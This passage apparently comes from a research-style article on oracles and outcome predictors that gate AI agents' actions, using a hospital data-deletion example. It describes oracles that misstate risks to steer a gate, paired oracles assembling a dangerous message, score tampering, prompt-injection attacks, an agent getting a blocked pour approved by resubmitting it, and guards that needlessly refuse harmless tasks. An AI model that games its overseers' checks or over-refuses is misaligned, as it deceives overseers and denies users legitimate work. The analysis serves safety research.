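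Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests. Researchers could ask a model about the same claim, both as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should and stay the same when the wording or language changes. They could also fine-tune an existing model on contextualized data with the new objective and compare it with an ordinary one. To test the theorem's assumptions, they could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. The search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many, but it could not prove the claim, because it might miss some.

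## Can an oracle learn what a plan would cause?

An oracle that honestly reports what it expects can still mislead the gate if it learned from records of what people did. People choose when to act, and their reasons for acting often affect the outcome.

### Deletions in the log and deletions by the agent

Suppose the hospital has a log of every time its technicians deleted the old copy after a data move. In 95 per cent of cases, the technician had verified that the new copy was complete, and 0.1 per cent of these deletions lost data that somebody needed. In the other 5 per cent, the new copy was incomplete and the technician deleted the old one anyway. Those deletions lost needed data only 20 per cent of the time, because most of the missing files were duplicates. The overall loss rate in the log is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 per cent, so a gate with a limit of 5 per cent would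 pass a deletion.

The agent, however, plans to delete without checking the copy. If half of all copies are complete at that point, its loss rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 20, or about 10 per cent, and the gate should block the plan. Deleting after an incomplete copy is no more dangerous for the agent than for a technician, but the agent would do it ten times as often, because technicians usually repeated a failed copy before they deleted anything.

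Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, introduced a notation for this difference. Write c for the state of the copy, complete or incomplete, and add up over both states:

P(loss | delete) = Σ P(loss | delete, c) × P(c | delete) = 1.1%

P(loss | do(delete)) = Σ P(loss | delete, c) × P(c) = 10%

The first line weights each state by how often it accompanied a deletion in the log, and the second by how often it occurs when the agent would delete. The word "do" means that someone carries out the action whether or not the usual reasons for it are present.

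The second calculation is correct only if nothing besides c influenced both the technicians' choices and the losses. Likewise, the earlier formula for harm, P(H = 1 | s, a), gives the effect of the agent's action only if the state s includes everything that influenced both people's choices in the data and the outcome.

Records often leave such things out. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) considers judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges probably rely partly on unrecorded information, so a model that ignores this may be badly wrong about what would happen under a different policy. If the hospital's log left out the state of the copy, the oracle would have only the 1.1 per cent.

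### Experiments, simulators and knowledge of the mechanism

The hospital could run an experiment where technicians copy old files to spare servers and delete the originals at random, regardless of the state of the copy. In 200 deletions, a risk of 10 per cent would produce about 20 losses, and a risk of 1.1 per cent about 2. Measuring small risks takes far more trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 deletions without a loss.

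A simulator can run that many deletions overnight, but its results reflect only the causes that its builders included.

Knowing the mechanism can make the experiment unnecessary. For example, a technician knows that a deletion destroys every record that exists nowhere else. The oracle can then calculate the effect of a deletion only from how often backups are incomplete and how often the missing files matter, which people can measure without deleting anything. The calculation will be wrong if the technician misunderstands the mechanism, for instance if a nightly job also deletes the files from the backup.

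### Plans that never run

The gate creates another gap in the data, because nobody finds out what a blocked plan would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and their standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe the outcome that a risk score should predict, such as whether the defendant would have failed to appear.

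Suppose the gate passes 900 plans and blocks 100, and the oracle forecast an average risk of 20 per cent for the blocked plans. Staff can eventually count the harms among the 900 and correct the oracle. The blocked plans are never carried out, so the hospital's records would be the same whether their true average risk was 20 per cent or 1 per cent. If it was 1 per cent, the gate stopped about 99 harmless plans.

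Retraining on the plans that ran can make the oracle worse. Suppose the gate passes deletions only when a recent backup exists, but nobody records which deletions had one. The new data contain many deletions and almost no losses, so the retrained oracle rates deletion as safe with or without a backup. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which every model the designers might deploy accepts only cases that turn out well, so the data from accepted cases contain no bad outcomes.

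Doctors face a milder form of the problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how they find out whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test. But an untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test may show which. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes such hidden outcomes from outcomes that occur only after acceptance. A blocked plan has no outcome to discover, so it belongs in the second group.

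The most direct remedy is to run a random sample of the blocked plans. If the executor runs 1 in 20 and the hospital counts each result 20 times, those results represent all the blocked plans. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a similar approach to screening job applicants, where a firm learns about applicants' quality only by interviewing them. A wasted interview takes a few hours, but if the hospital ran 100 blocked plans with a true risk of 20 per cent, about 20 would cause harm, only to confirm that blocking them was correct.

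This correction works only if every kind of plan has some chance of running. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers exact results if that condition holds and if chance alone decides which outcomes people observe among cases with the same recorded facts. When the decision-maker has unrecorded information, the paper can generally give only a range. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that real decisions often violate the first condition, because some defendants are not eligible for bail. A gate with a fixed limit violates it for every plan above the limit.

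The hospital could instead assign plans at random to one of two gates, with limits of 5 and 15 per cent. Plans with forecasts between those limits would then run about half the time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies of bail that compared strict and lenient judges in much the same way. The hospital would still learn nothing about plans with forecasts above 15 per cent.

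Other remedies replace the missing outcomes with guesses. One method takes cases that several experts consistently rejected and assumes they would have ended badly. This would be circular if the experts were copies of one oracle, because they would all wrongly block the same plans. Lenders use data on accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid, but a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik, cited in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), found that this works only under narrow conditions. Where a treatment decision hides whether a patient would have recovered, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses medical experts' guesses to evaluate the case. The choice of method can also be a legal matter. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tested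 five ways of handling denied bail on Pennsylvania court records and assessed whether each would be legitimate in a bail decision.

Sometimes staff can check the facts a forecast depended on without running the plan. After the gate blocks the deletion, they can count the records on both servers. If the copy is incomplete, the block was probably right, and staff have a new training example for the oracle after a few minutes of work. This kind of check is much less useful when the danger is how people would react to the plan.

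### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The gate's response can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose the hospital's plan has a 12 per cent chance of losing appointments if it runs and no chance if the gate blocks it. The hospital asks the oracle, "How likely are we to lose appointments in this move?" No single number is correct, because a forecast above 5 per cent stops the plan and reduces the risk to zero, while any lower forecast, or one of exactly 5 per cent, lets the plan run with a 12 per cent risk.

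*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They also describe a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. If that chance is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the forecast, a forecast of 75 per cent matches the actual chance, because 60 + 15 = 75. But a forecast of about 83 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin easier to predict, and the second effect is larger.

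The oracle's final forecast depends on how it is trained. If developers repeatedly retrain it on the latest throws, a first forecast of 70 per cent makes the coin land heads 74 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 74 per cent, then 74.8, and so on towards 75. If they instead deploy many versions and keep the one with the best score, they get one that forecasts 83 per cent. Consequence invariance rules out selecting versions by their scores after deployment.

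Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. A gate violates the second condition, because forecasts of 4.9 and 5.1 per cent lead to opposite decisions. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that calibrated forecasts can be found even then, if the predictor may randomise its answers. For the hospital's question, the oracle could answer 5 per cent in about 42 rounds out of 100 and very slightly more in the rest. The plan would run 42 per cent of the time and lose appointments in 12 per cent of those runs, so the overall rate would be 5 per cent, as forecast. The oracle would be well calibrated on average, but the hospital would in effect be deciding at random whether to run the plan.

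Perdomo gives a similar example. A predictor that always forecasts about 50 per cent passes very demanding calibration tests but explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its squared error is about 0.25, whereas always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would make the forecast outcome so likely that the error would be only 0.01.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built to predict whatever people ask, and the worry that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Readers disagreed about whether ordinary training would produce such a machine. Gradient descent adjusts a forecast towards the outcome in the data, without rewarding it for influencing that outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) nevertheless lists ways the behaviour could arise. A model might search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or it might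 learn from historical data and start using its influence once deployed. Developers might also train powerful models without gradient descent.

The hospital could ask what would happen if the plan ran and what would happen if it didn't. The gate's decision no longer changes the right answer to either question. But the hospital can score only the forecast for the option it takes, and *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that the predictor can therefore influence the choice by lying about the other option. Suppose the plan has a 12 per cent risk and leaving the records in place has a 1 per cent risk. The average squared penalty for an honest forecast is 0.106 for the plan, but only 0.01 for leaving the records. An oracle trying to minimise its penalty would overstate the plan's risk, for example by claiming it is 40 per cent, so that the gate blocks the plan and the hospital never scores the false forecast.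 *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors, so that none of them gains an advantage by making events easier for everyone to predict.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Another option is to ask what would happen if nobody used the forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) writes this as E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], the expected outcome Y for a case with features X if nobody had deployed the system.

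Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build a reward around this idea. They assume the worst about the oracle, which is that it is arbitrarily intelligent and will choose any answer that gets it released. In their counterfactual oracle, a random draw occasionally triggers an erasure, which means that nobody ever reads the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer and F is the true value. I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative of the squared error is one such rule.

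Suppose 1 round in 100 is an erasure, and the hospital asks how many patients will miss an appointment next week because the booking site is frozen. The oracle answers 40. In an ordinary round, the hospital shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0 before staff read the answer. Staff then phone the patients most at risk, and only 15 miss their appointments. In an erasure, nobody reads the answer or phones anyone. A program counts 43 missed appointments at the end of the week and gives a reward of −(43 − 40)² = −9. The answer affects the reward only in erasures, so the oracle does best by giving the expected number for a week in which nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing by frightening or flattering the staff.

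Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70 per cent of its usual profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For example, a company that usually earned 6 would earn 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. As the design intends, the network learned to predict what would happen in erasures, when nobody saw the prediction, so its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in public ones.

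The hospital must run a plan in the erasures to ask the oracle about it. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when an erasure happens. If, as a precaution, the hospital blocks every plan whose forecast it has erased, the oracle correctly predicts almost no losses in an erasure and reports a risk near zero. The gate then passes the plan in every round without an erasure.

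If the hospital does run the plans, 1,000 plans with a 12 per cent risk each would lead to about ten unchecked runs, one or two of them harmful. The hospital might accept that if the harm is lost appointments. But no training round is safe for a plan that could kill patients or destroy the only copy of the records, because the oracle learns from the disaster only if it happens while nobody reads the warning. Making erasures rarer reduces disasters and training in the same proportion.

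Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, because of the random draw, the oracle cannot tell in advance which rounds count for training, so it cannot behave well only in those. He also lists remaining dangers, including a trained network that pursues something other than its score. Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical machine computes the score, so the system might still look for ways to tamper with it. The design also fails if a second oracle answers the same question during an erasure, because the first oracle may then predict what people will do after reading the second one's answer, which brings the influence back. Another commenter feared that separate groups, each with its own counterfactual oracle, could cause this by accident unless they erased the same rounds.

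### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose its answer from a list. The designers write the list and include only answers they have good reason to think harmless, perhaps just "yes" and "no". The oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination.

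Using several oracles can create the same danger. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half before they receive the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

People always read this oracle's answers, so an answer can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. "Did the tool copy every record?" is a good question because the oracle's reply doesn't change the records.

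"Will this plan cause harm?" is a bad question for the oracle if a gate uses the answer to decide whether the plan runs. Suppose the oracle earns 1 point when its answer matches what happens, and the plan has a 90 per cent chance of causing harm. If the oracle answers "no", the plan runs and the answer is right 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.1 points. If it answers "yes", the gate blocks the plan, no harm follows, and the oracle earns 0 points because its answer counts as wrong. Training would teach the oracle to answer "no". Giving it a point for every blocked plan would teach it to answer "yes" to every plan.

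A short answer is also riskier when a planner is involved, because a one-bit "no" can release a ten-thousand-line plan that the oracle's designers have never read.

When an outcome is hard to judge on its own, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing it with another. Someone choosing research projects could fund the oracle's pick and a random one from the list, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turns out. If the hospital already knows that certain copying schedules are harmless, it could compare them this way.

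| Question about the plan | Counterfactual oracle | Short-list oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool copy every record? | Yes, if a program counts them | Yes |
| How many patients will miss appointments during the freeze? | Yes, for a week when nobody reads the forecast | Not reliably, if staff act on the answer |
| Which harmless copying schedule is fastest? | Only if the hospital tests the schedules in erasures | Yes, with a random schedule for comparison |
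| Will deleting the old copy lose appointments? | Only if the deletion runs unchecked in erasures | No, if the answer decides whether it runs |
| Will the plan cause an irreversible disaster? | No safe way to train it | No, for the same reason as the deletion |

### Can an oracle learn causes without acting?

Releasing blocked plans, deleting at random and running plans during erasures are all ways to learn about causes by acting. Bengio doesn't want his predictor to learn that way. His *AI Scientists* describes a system modelled on an ideal scientist who builds theories but runs no experiments. The later design by Bengio and colleagues likewise learns from a fixed dataset.

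*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that nobody can work out the correct causal model without either acting or making causal assumptions. If two things are correlated, one may cause the other, both may have a common cause, or the way people selected the data may have linked them. Reinforcement learning lets an AI discover new causes by trying things, but Bengio considers it the most dangerous kind of training. The post concludes that a predictor built on conditional probabilities would learn only associations, however much data it received.

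Suppose the planner now proposes running the technicians' checking tool before the deletion. In the hospital's log, the copies were complete when technicians ran this tool. The tool may have found missing records, which the technicians then copied again. Or it may miss most gaps, and the copies were complete because careful technicians also used a better copying tool. If the log doesn't mention the copying tool, it fits both explanations equally well. The planner's extra step would lower the risk from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent if the first explanation is right, but leave it near 10 per cent if the second is.

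A commenter replied that the necessary assumptions are easy to find. Causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they describe something as a cause. The order of events doesn't settle the hospital's case, since the check comes before the deletion under both explanations. People's descriptions are more useful, since a technician's note that "the check found three missing tables, so I copied them again" is good evidence for the first explanation. The original critic answered that such a system would only index what people already know, and would not be a scientist.

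That answer underestimates records, which can include the results of experiments. If the software vendor once ran the checking tool before a random half of its deletions, a predictor can learn the tool's effect from the published results without deleting anything itself. An oracle could also follow Karnofsky's rule for tools and recommend, rather than run, the experiment that would distinguish the two explanations. The objection is stronger for plans unlike anything anyone has tried, because no such results exist for them.

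Until someone runs the trial, a longer log doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same records. If they started out equally likely, the averaged risk is about 5 per cent, right at the hospital's limit. A gate that uses the worse of the two explanations would calculate a risk of 10 per cent and block the plan.

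## How well do outcome predictors work for present-day agents?

Researchers have already built outcome predictors for agents that browse websites, operate phones and edit files. Most are language models, and developers make them in one of three ways. The simplest is to prompt an existing model with the current screen, the proposed action and a list of rules, and ask it what will happen. The second is to fine-tune a model on records of a state, an action and the state that followed. The third is to train one model jointly to forecast what comes next and to judge the risk, so that it learns which future details matter for judging it.

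### A prompted language model as the oracle

SafePred, the guard that Chen and colleagues built for agents that operate computers, works by prompting. A language model first turns safety documents into a list of policies and merges the duplicates. The list also includes a general policy against actions that don't serve the task. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the predictor receives a text description of the interface, the action, the task, the policies, the agent's current plan and up to seven recent steps. A single answer then covers three things:

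1. How the interface will change right after the action, and what the action means for the rest of the task. It may move the task forward, block a later step or be impossible to undo.
2. Which policies the action would violate, with a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. If there is a violation, a safer way to do the task.

In the published examples, an action with a score above 0.7 does not run. The agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The model writes its long-term forecast as a general description based on the present state. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating the future step by step, because such simulations drift from reality and an attacker can interfere at any stage.

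In one case, an agent had to write and test a script that made a folder read-only, and running the script required an administrator's password. The predictor forecast that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the prompt, and gave the action a score of 0.8. The agent instead waited for the user to enter the real password. In another case, an agent kept clicking the same bookmark button without any effect. This also scored 0.8, because the clicks violated the policy against actions that don't serve the task. The score therefore covers both harmful and useless actions, so the hospital could not compare it with a 5 per cent limit on the chance of losing appointments.

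Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks. In some, an attacker has planted instructions in a document or email (prompt injection), and in others the agent may do something unsafe on its own. WASP tests web agents with instructions planted on GitHub and Reddit pages. The agent ran on GPT-4o and the predictor on Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, the main system used for comparison, also used Qwen3-Max to check the agent's output against policies, but it did not predict outcomes.

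| Guard | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best results in every column, and it made the agent both safer and better at its tasks. Each task used about 248,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with SafePred, compared with 133,000 without a guard. Tasks also took about three times as long, similar to HarmonyGuard.

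### How much of the gain comes from forecasting?

A predictive guard should do best on risks that appear late. Chen and colleagues list 44 OS-Harm tasks with such risks, for example storing a password in plain text. Their percentages imply that the agent followed the policies in 41 of these tasks both without a guard and with HarmonyGuard, and in all 44 with SafePred. With the general safety prompt, the agent also followed the policies in all 44 tasks but completed only one of them.

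The paper gives a completion rate of 35 per cent for SafePred on these tasks, but that is the rate for the whole benchmark. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks (25 per cent) with SafePred and 10 without a guard. Chen and colleagues also use the 35 per cent figure when they test SafePred with parts removed, so removing the long-term forecast appears to reduce completion more than it did. Without that forecast, the agent completed 10 tasks instead of 11 and followed the policies in about 41 instead of 44.

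Forecasting also made little difference to the judgement of single actions. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred labelled 90.6 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 89.5 per cent for HarmonyGuard and 89.4 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that classifies text by a given policy. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe actions, compared with 2.5 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. At SafePred's rate, a harmless run of 20 actions would have a 60 per cent chance of at least one false block if the mistakes were independent.

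Much of the gain in completed tasks probably comes from the advice the agent gets after a block. When Chen and colleagues removed the advice on individual steps, the agent still followed the policies in all 44 tasks with delayed risks but completed only 7 of them.

They also trained a smaller predictor, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 forecasts written by larger models. With this predictor, the agent followed the policies in 94 per cent of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23 per cent. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this result is weak evidence of how the small model would handle unfamiliar tasks.

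### Learning from recorded screens

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a predictor for agents that operate phones. The guard first checks the user's instruction, then checks each action by looking one step ahead. It describes the predicted next screen in a sentence, such as "the screen moves to the payment page", because safety usually depends on what a screen does, not how it looks.

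Yu and colleagues built the predictor by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on 148,000 examples. About 48,000 were yes-or-no questions about the next screen, and 33,000 paired a screen and an action with a description of the result and a safety label. Recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, so the rest were text only, with 59,000 general safety examples and 8,000 written descriptions of phone actions.

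Other AI models wrote most of the labels, and some of the labels are very cautious. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and the label for clicking the checkout button is "unsafe" because of the payment.

After training, the predictor answered 76.2 per cent of the questions about the next screen correctly, so it was wrong on nearly one in four even when predicting a single step ahead. The same model before training scored 70.2 per cent, GPT-5.1 scored 72.7 per cent and people scored 83.2 per cent. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common.

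Learning to predict what will happen next also does not teach a model what is dangerous. Yu and colleagues compared SeerGuard's predictor with MobileWorld, a version of the same base model fine-tuned only to predict phone screens. The models were given complete recordings of phone use, half of them unsafe. MobileWorld identified 51 per cent of the unsafe recordings, compared with 64 per cent for the base model and 79 per cent for SeerGuard's predictor. But SeerGuard's predictor also flagged about four in ten safe recordings, so most of its alarms would be false where harm is rare (see the earlier calculation about base rates). And since the unsafe recordings included the unsafe step, the test measured how well the models recognise such steps more than how well they foresee them.

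For the main test, Yu and colleagues used MobileSafetyBench, with 150 high-risk tasks that an agent should refuse and 100 low-risk tasks that it should complete. Their cost score is

0.8 × share of high-risk tasks completed + 0.2 × share of low-risk tasks refused.

With SeerGuard, the score for an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.347 to 0.135. The paper reports this score and a related one under several weightings, so readers can work out the underlying shares.

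| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

The guard prevented about two-thirds of the high-risk completions for each agent, but the two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer of the harmless tasks. The cost score understates this loss because it gives an unnecessary refusal only a quarter of the weight of a dangerous completion. Checking an action took about 1.7 seconds, yet the Qwen agent's average task became slightly shorter, partly because a refusal ends a task early.

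### Training foresight and judgement together

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model called Vanguard, which started as Qwen3-8B. Vanguard learns by trial and reward which forecasts help it judge, whereas SeerGuard learns from fixed examples. It writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then reads this summary with the record of the run so far and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label stops the agent.

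In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets up a graphics tool that needs a certain driver, and later plans to install a newer driver on the same computer to train a model. The installation looks routine but would break the graphics tool. To catch this, the guard has to connect the installation to the agent's much earlier setup of the tool.

The training data consist of 75,180 partial runs, all of them simulated. One language model played the agent, another invented the outputs of its tools, and GPT-5.5 wrote the safety labels and summarised what happened next. In training, the model writes eight different forecasts for the same partial run and makes eight judgements from each. The reward for a forecast is

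(1 − λ) × similarity to what really followed + λ × usefulness,

where usefulness is the average score of the eight judgements, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Suppose a forecast has a similarity of 0.6 and leads to six correct judgements out of eight. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, it earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675.

Both parts of the reward mattered. Rewarding similarity alone doubled the average rate of successful attacks on three benchmarks, from 7.2 to 14.5 per cent. Rewarding usefulness alone raised it to 12.9 per cent and reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 68 to 39 per cent. A model rewarded only for usefulness might describe a disaster whenever a run looks suspicious, whether or not it expects that disaster, which would make its forecast a verdict on the run rather than a prediction.

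On four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 39.7 per cent of cases on average without a guard, in 23.0 per cent with six other defences and in 7.1 per cent with Vanguard. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 7.5 per cent, was on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans for operating a computer. For some of these tests, the figures also include unsafe actions that nobody provoked. Xiong and colleagues trained each version once and ran each evaluation once, so they did not measure how much the results vary by chance.

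They also tested whether the forecasts helped. When the trained model had to judge without writing a forecast first, attack success on three benchmarks rose from 7.2 to 12.3 per cent. When it received a summary of what really happened next, the rate fell to 5.2 per cent. This is the best evidence among these guards that the content of a forecast matters. The first comparison is weaker evidence than the second, because a model trained to judge with a summary might do worse without one even if the summaries were uninformative.

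Early warnings were much less reliable, because much of the guard's protection depended on evidence that appeared late. When the guard saw only the first quarter of each run, 28.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. That fell to 17.5 per cent when it saw half the run, 12.1 per cent with three-quarters and 7.2 per cent with all of it.

### A forecast that nobody can read

Language models are slow, and the longer a run gets, the more they have to read before each check. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network, which summarises the run in a fixed-size list of numbers and updates the list with each action. A check therefore takes about 25 milliseconds however long the run has been.

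The network first learns from agent runs to predict a numerical summary of the next observation. It then learns from labels that mark the first hazardous step in a run. Each earlier step gets a label of exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), where d is the number of steps until the hazard and ρ controls how quickly the labels shrink with distance from the hazard. If ρ is 2, the step just before the hazard gets 1, the step before that 0.61, and the one before that 0.37. Steps too far from the hazard get 0.

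At run time, the network gives one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. For example, an agent may find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. The second score should rise before the agent creates the link. The guard allows, holds or blocks each action by comparing the scores with thresholds, which Lin and colleagues set based on the scores that safe runs produce.

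Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe long runs. A guard that stopped every run at the first step would score 100 per cent, so the figure means little without a measure of false alarms. In a test with live agents, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.92 per cent and preserved 90.38 per cent of task utility, the best trade-off among the guards tested.

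DreamGuard's forecast is fast but hard for people to check because it is a list of numbers. It doesn't give hospital staff a specific concern to follow up, such as a doubt about the outside clinic.

### Advice or a gate?

Researchers have evaluated these guards mainly by how the runs turn out. Zhao and colleagues examined what happens during a run: how agents use forecasts, whether the forecasts are accurate and whether their content affects what the agent does.

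The study compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate, which sent blocked actions back for revision. Four language models served as agents, and in the main comparison each also made its own forecasts. The forecasting method follows SafePred.

One test environment, HarnessAudit, contains office-like tasks with rules about which tools, files and information each agent may use. The table gives its scores out of 100 for following these rules and completing the task.

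| Agent | No forecast: safety / completion | Advice: safety / completion | Gate: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Advice made two agents slightly less safe and two slightly safer. The gate raised the safety scores of all four by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but two of them completed clearly less of their tasks. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report three sets of results for Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts, and its safety score varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across them.

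The gate did worse in IS-Bench, a simulation of household tasks. The most useful score there is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. With the gate, it rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini, but fell from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent for GLM and slightly for the other two models. The study's title, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, therefore fits the household results better than the office results, where the gate always helped.

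These results are less favourable than those in the SafePred paper, where the guard also helped the agent complete more tasks. One possible reason is that GPT-4o completed only 22 per cent of OS-Harm tasks on its own, so good advice could help it a lot. The newer agents already scored above 80 for completion on the office tasks, so they had less room to improve.

The gate also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per office task (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.2 times as many). The extra tokens come from forecasting, rereading the history and rules, and revising blocked actions.

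Using a different model as the predictor did not remove the trade-off between safety and task completion. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash raised the safety score by 2.7 points and forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 3.7, compared with 8.3 for Qwen's own forecasts. Task completion fell slightly in each case. These results don't support the idea that a different model makes a better checker, but the test did not include agents that were trying to get past the checker, which is the case where separating the checker from the agent matters most.

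### What agents do with a forecast

Agents often didn't ask for a forecast when asking was optional. They consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of office runs and at most 16 per cent of household runs, where GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it. After a consultation in the office tasks, the agent proposed a different action about nine times out of ten, but at most 20 per cent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

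Zhao and colleagues cite similar findings from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian and colleagues, 2026). In some cases, agents rarely used an available world model or misread its predictions. Requiring them to simulate before acting did not consistently improve their performance.

In some recorded runs, the forecast did not help. In one, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked the predictor about filing it. The predictor found no violation because the report contained no social security numbers or other private details. The agent took this as permission and filed the report, but the evaluator recorded a violation because the agent had broken a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

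In one simulated household task with the gate, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, but the predictor now gave a risk score of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would keep the risk manageable. So the agent got a blocked action approved just by proposing it again, and the run failed its safety check.

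### Accuracy further ahead

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on its own by giving seven predictors recorded runs and asking whether a particular later action would break a rule. That action was up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes it with private details and then confirms that it is finished. Only the third action is a violation, so a predictor that flags the fourth is wrong.

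Overall accuracy often stayed fairly steady as the predictors looked further ahead, but for several models the share of risky actions they caught dropped sharply beyond the first action. They also became worse at naming the rule that the agent would break. By contrast, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model made to simulate agents' environments, kept a comparatively stable detection rate when it forecast the later action directly. Working through the intermediate steps one at a time did not reliably help. At six actions ahead, with the task's rules supplied, this method made Qwen3.5-27B more accurate overall but worse at detecting risk.

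The usefulness of a text-based world model depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the agents' behaviour its training covered, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary of *From Word to World* (Li and colleagues, 2026). This may explain why accuracy varies so much. A predictor trained on thousands of booking sites may still forecast badly for the hospital's own server.

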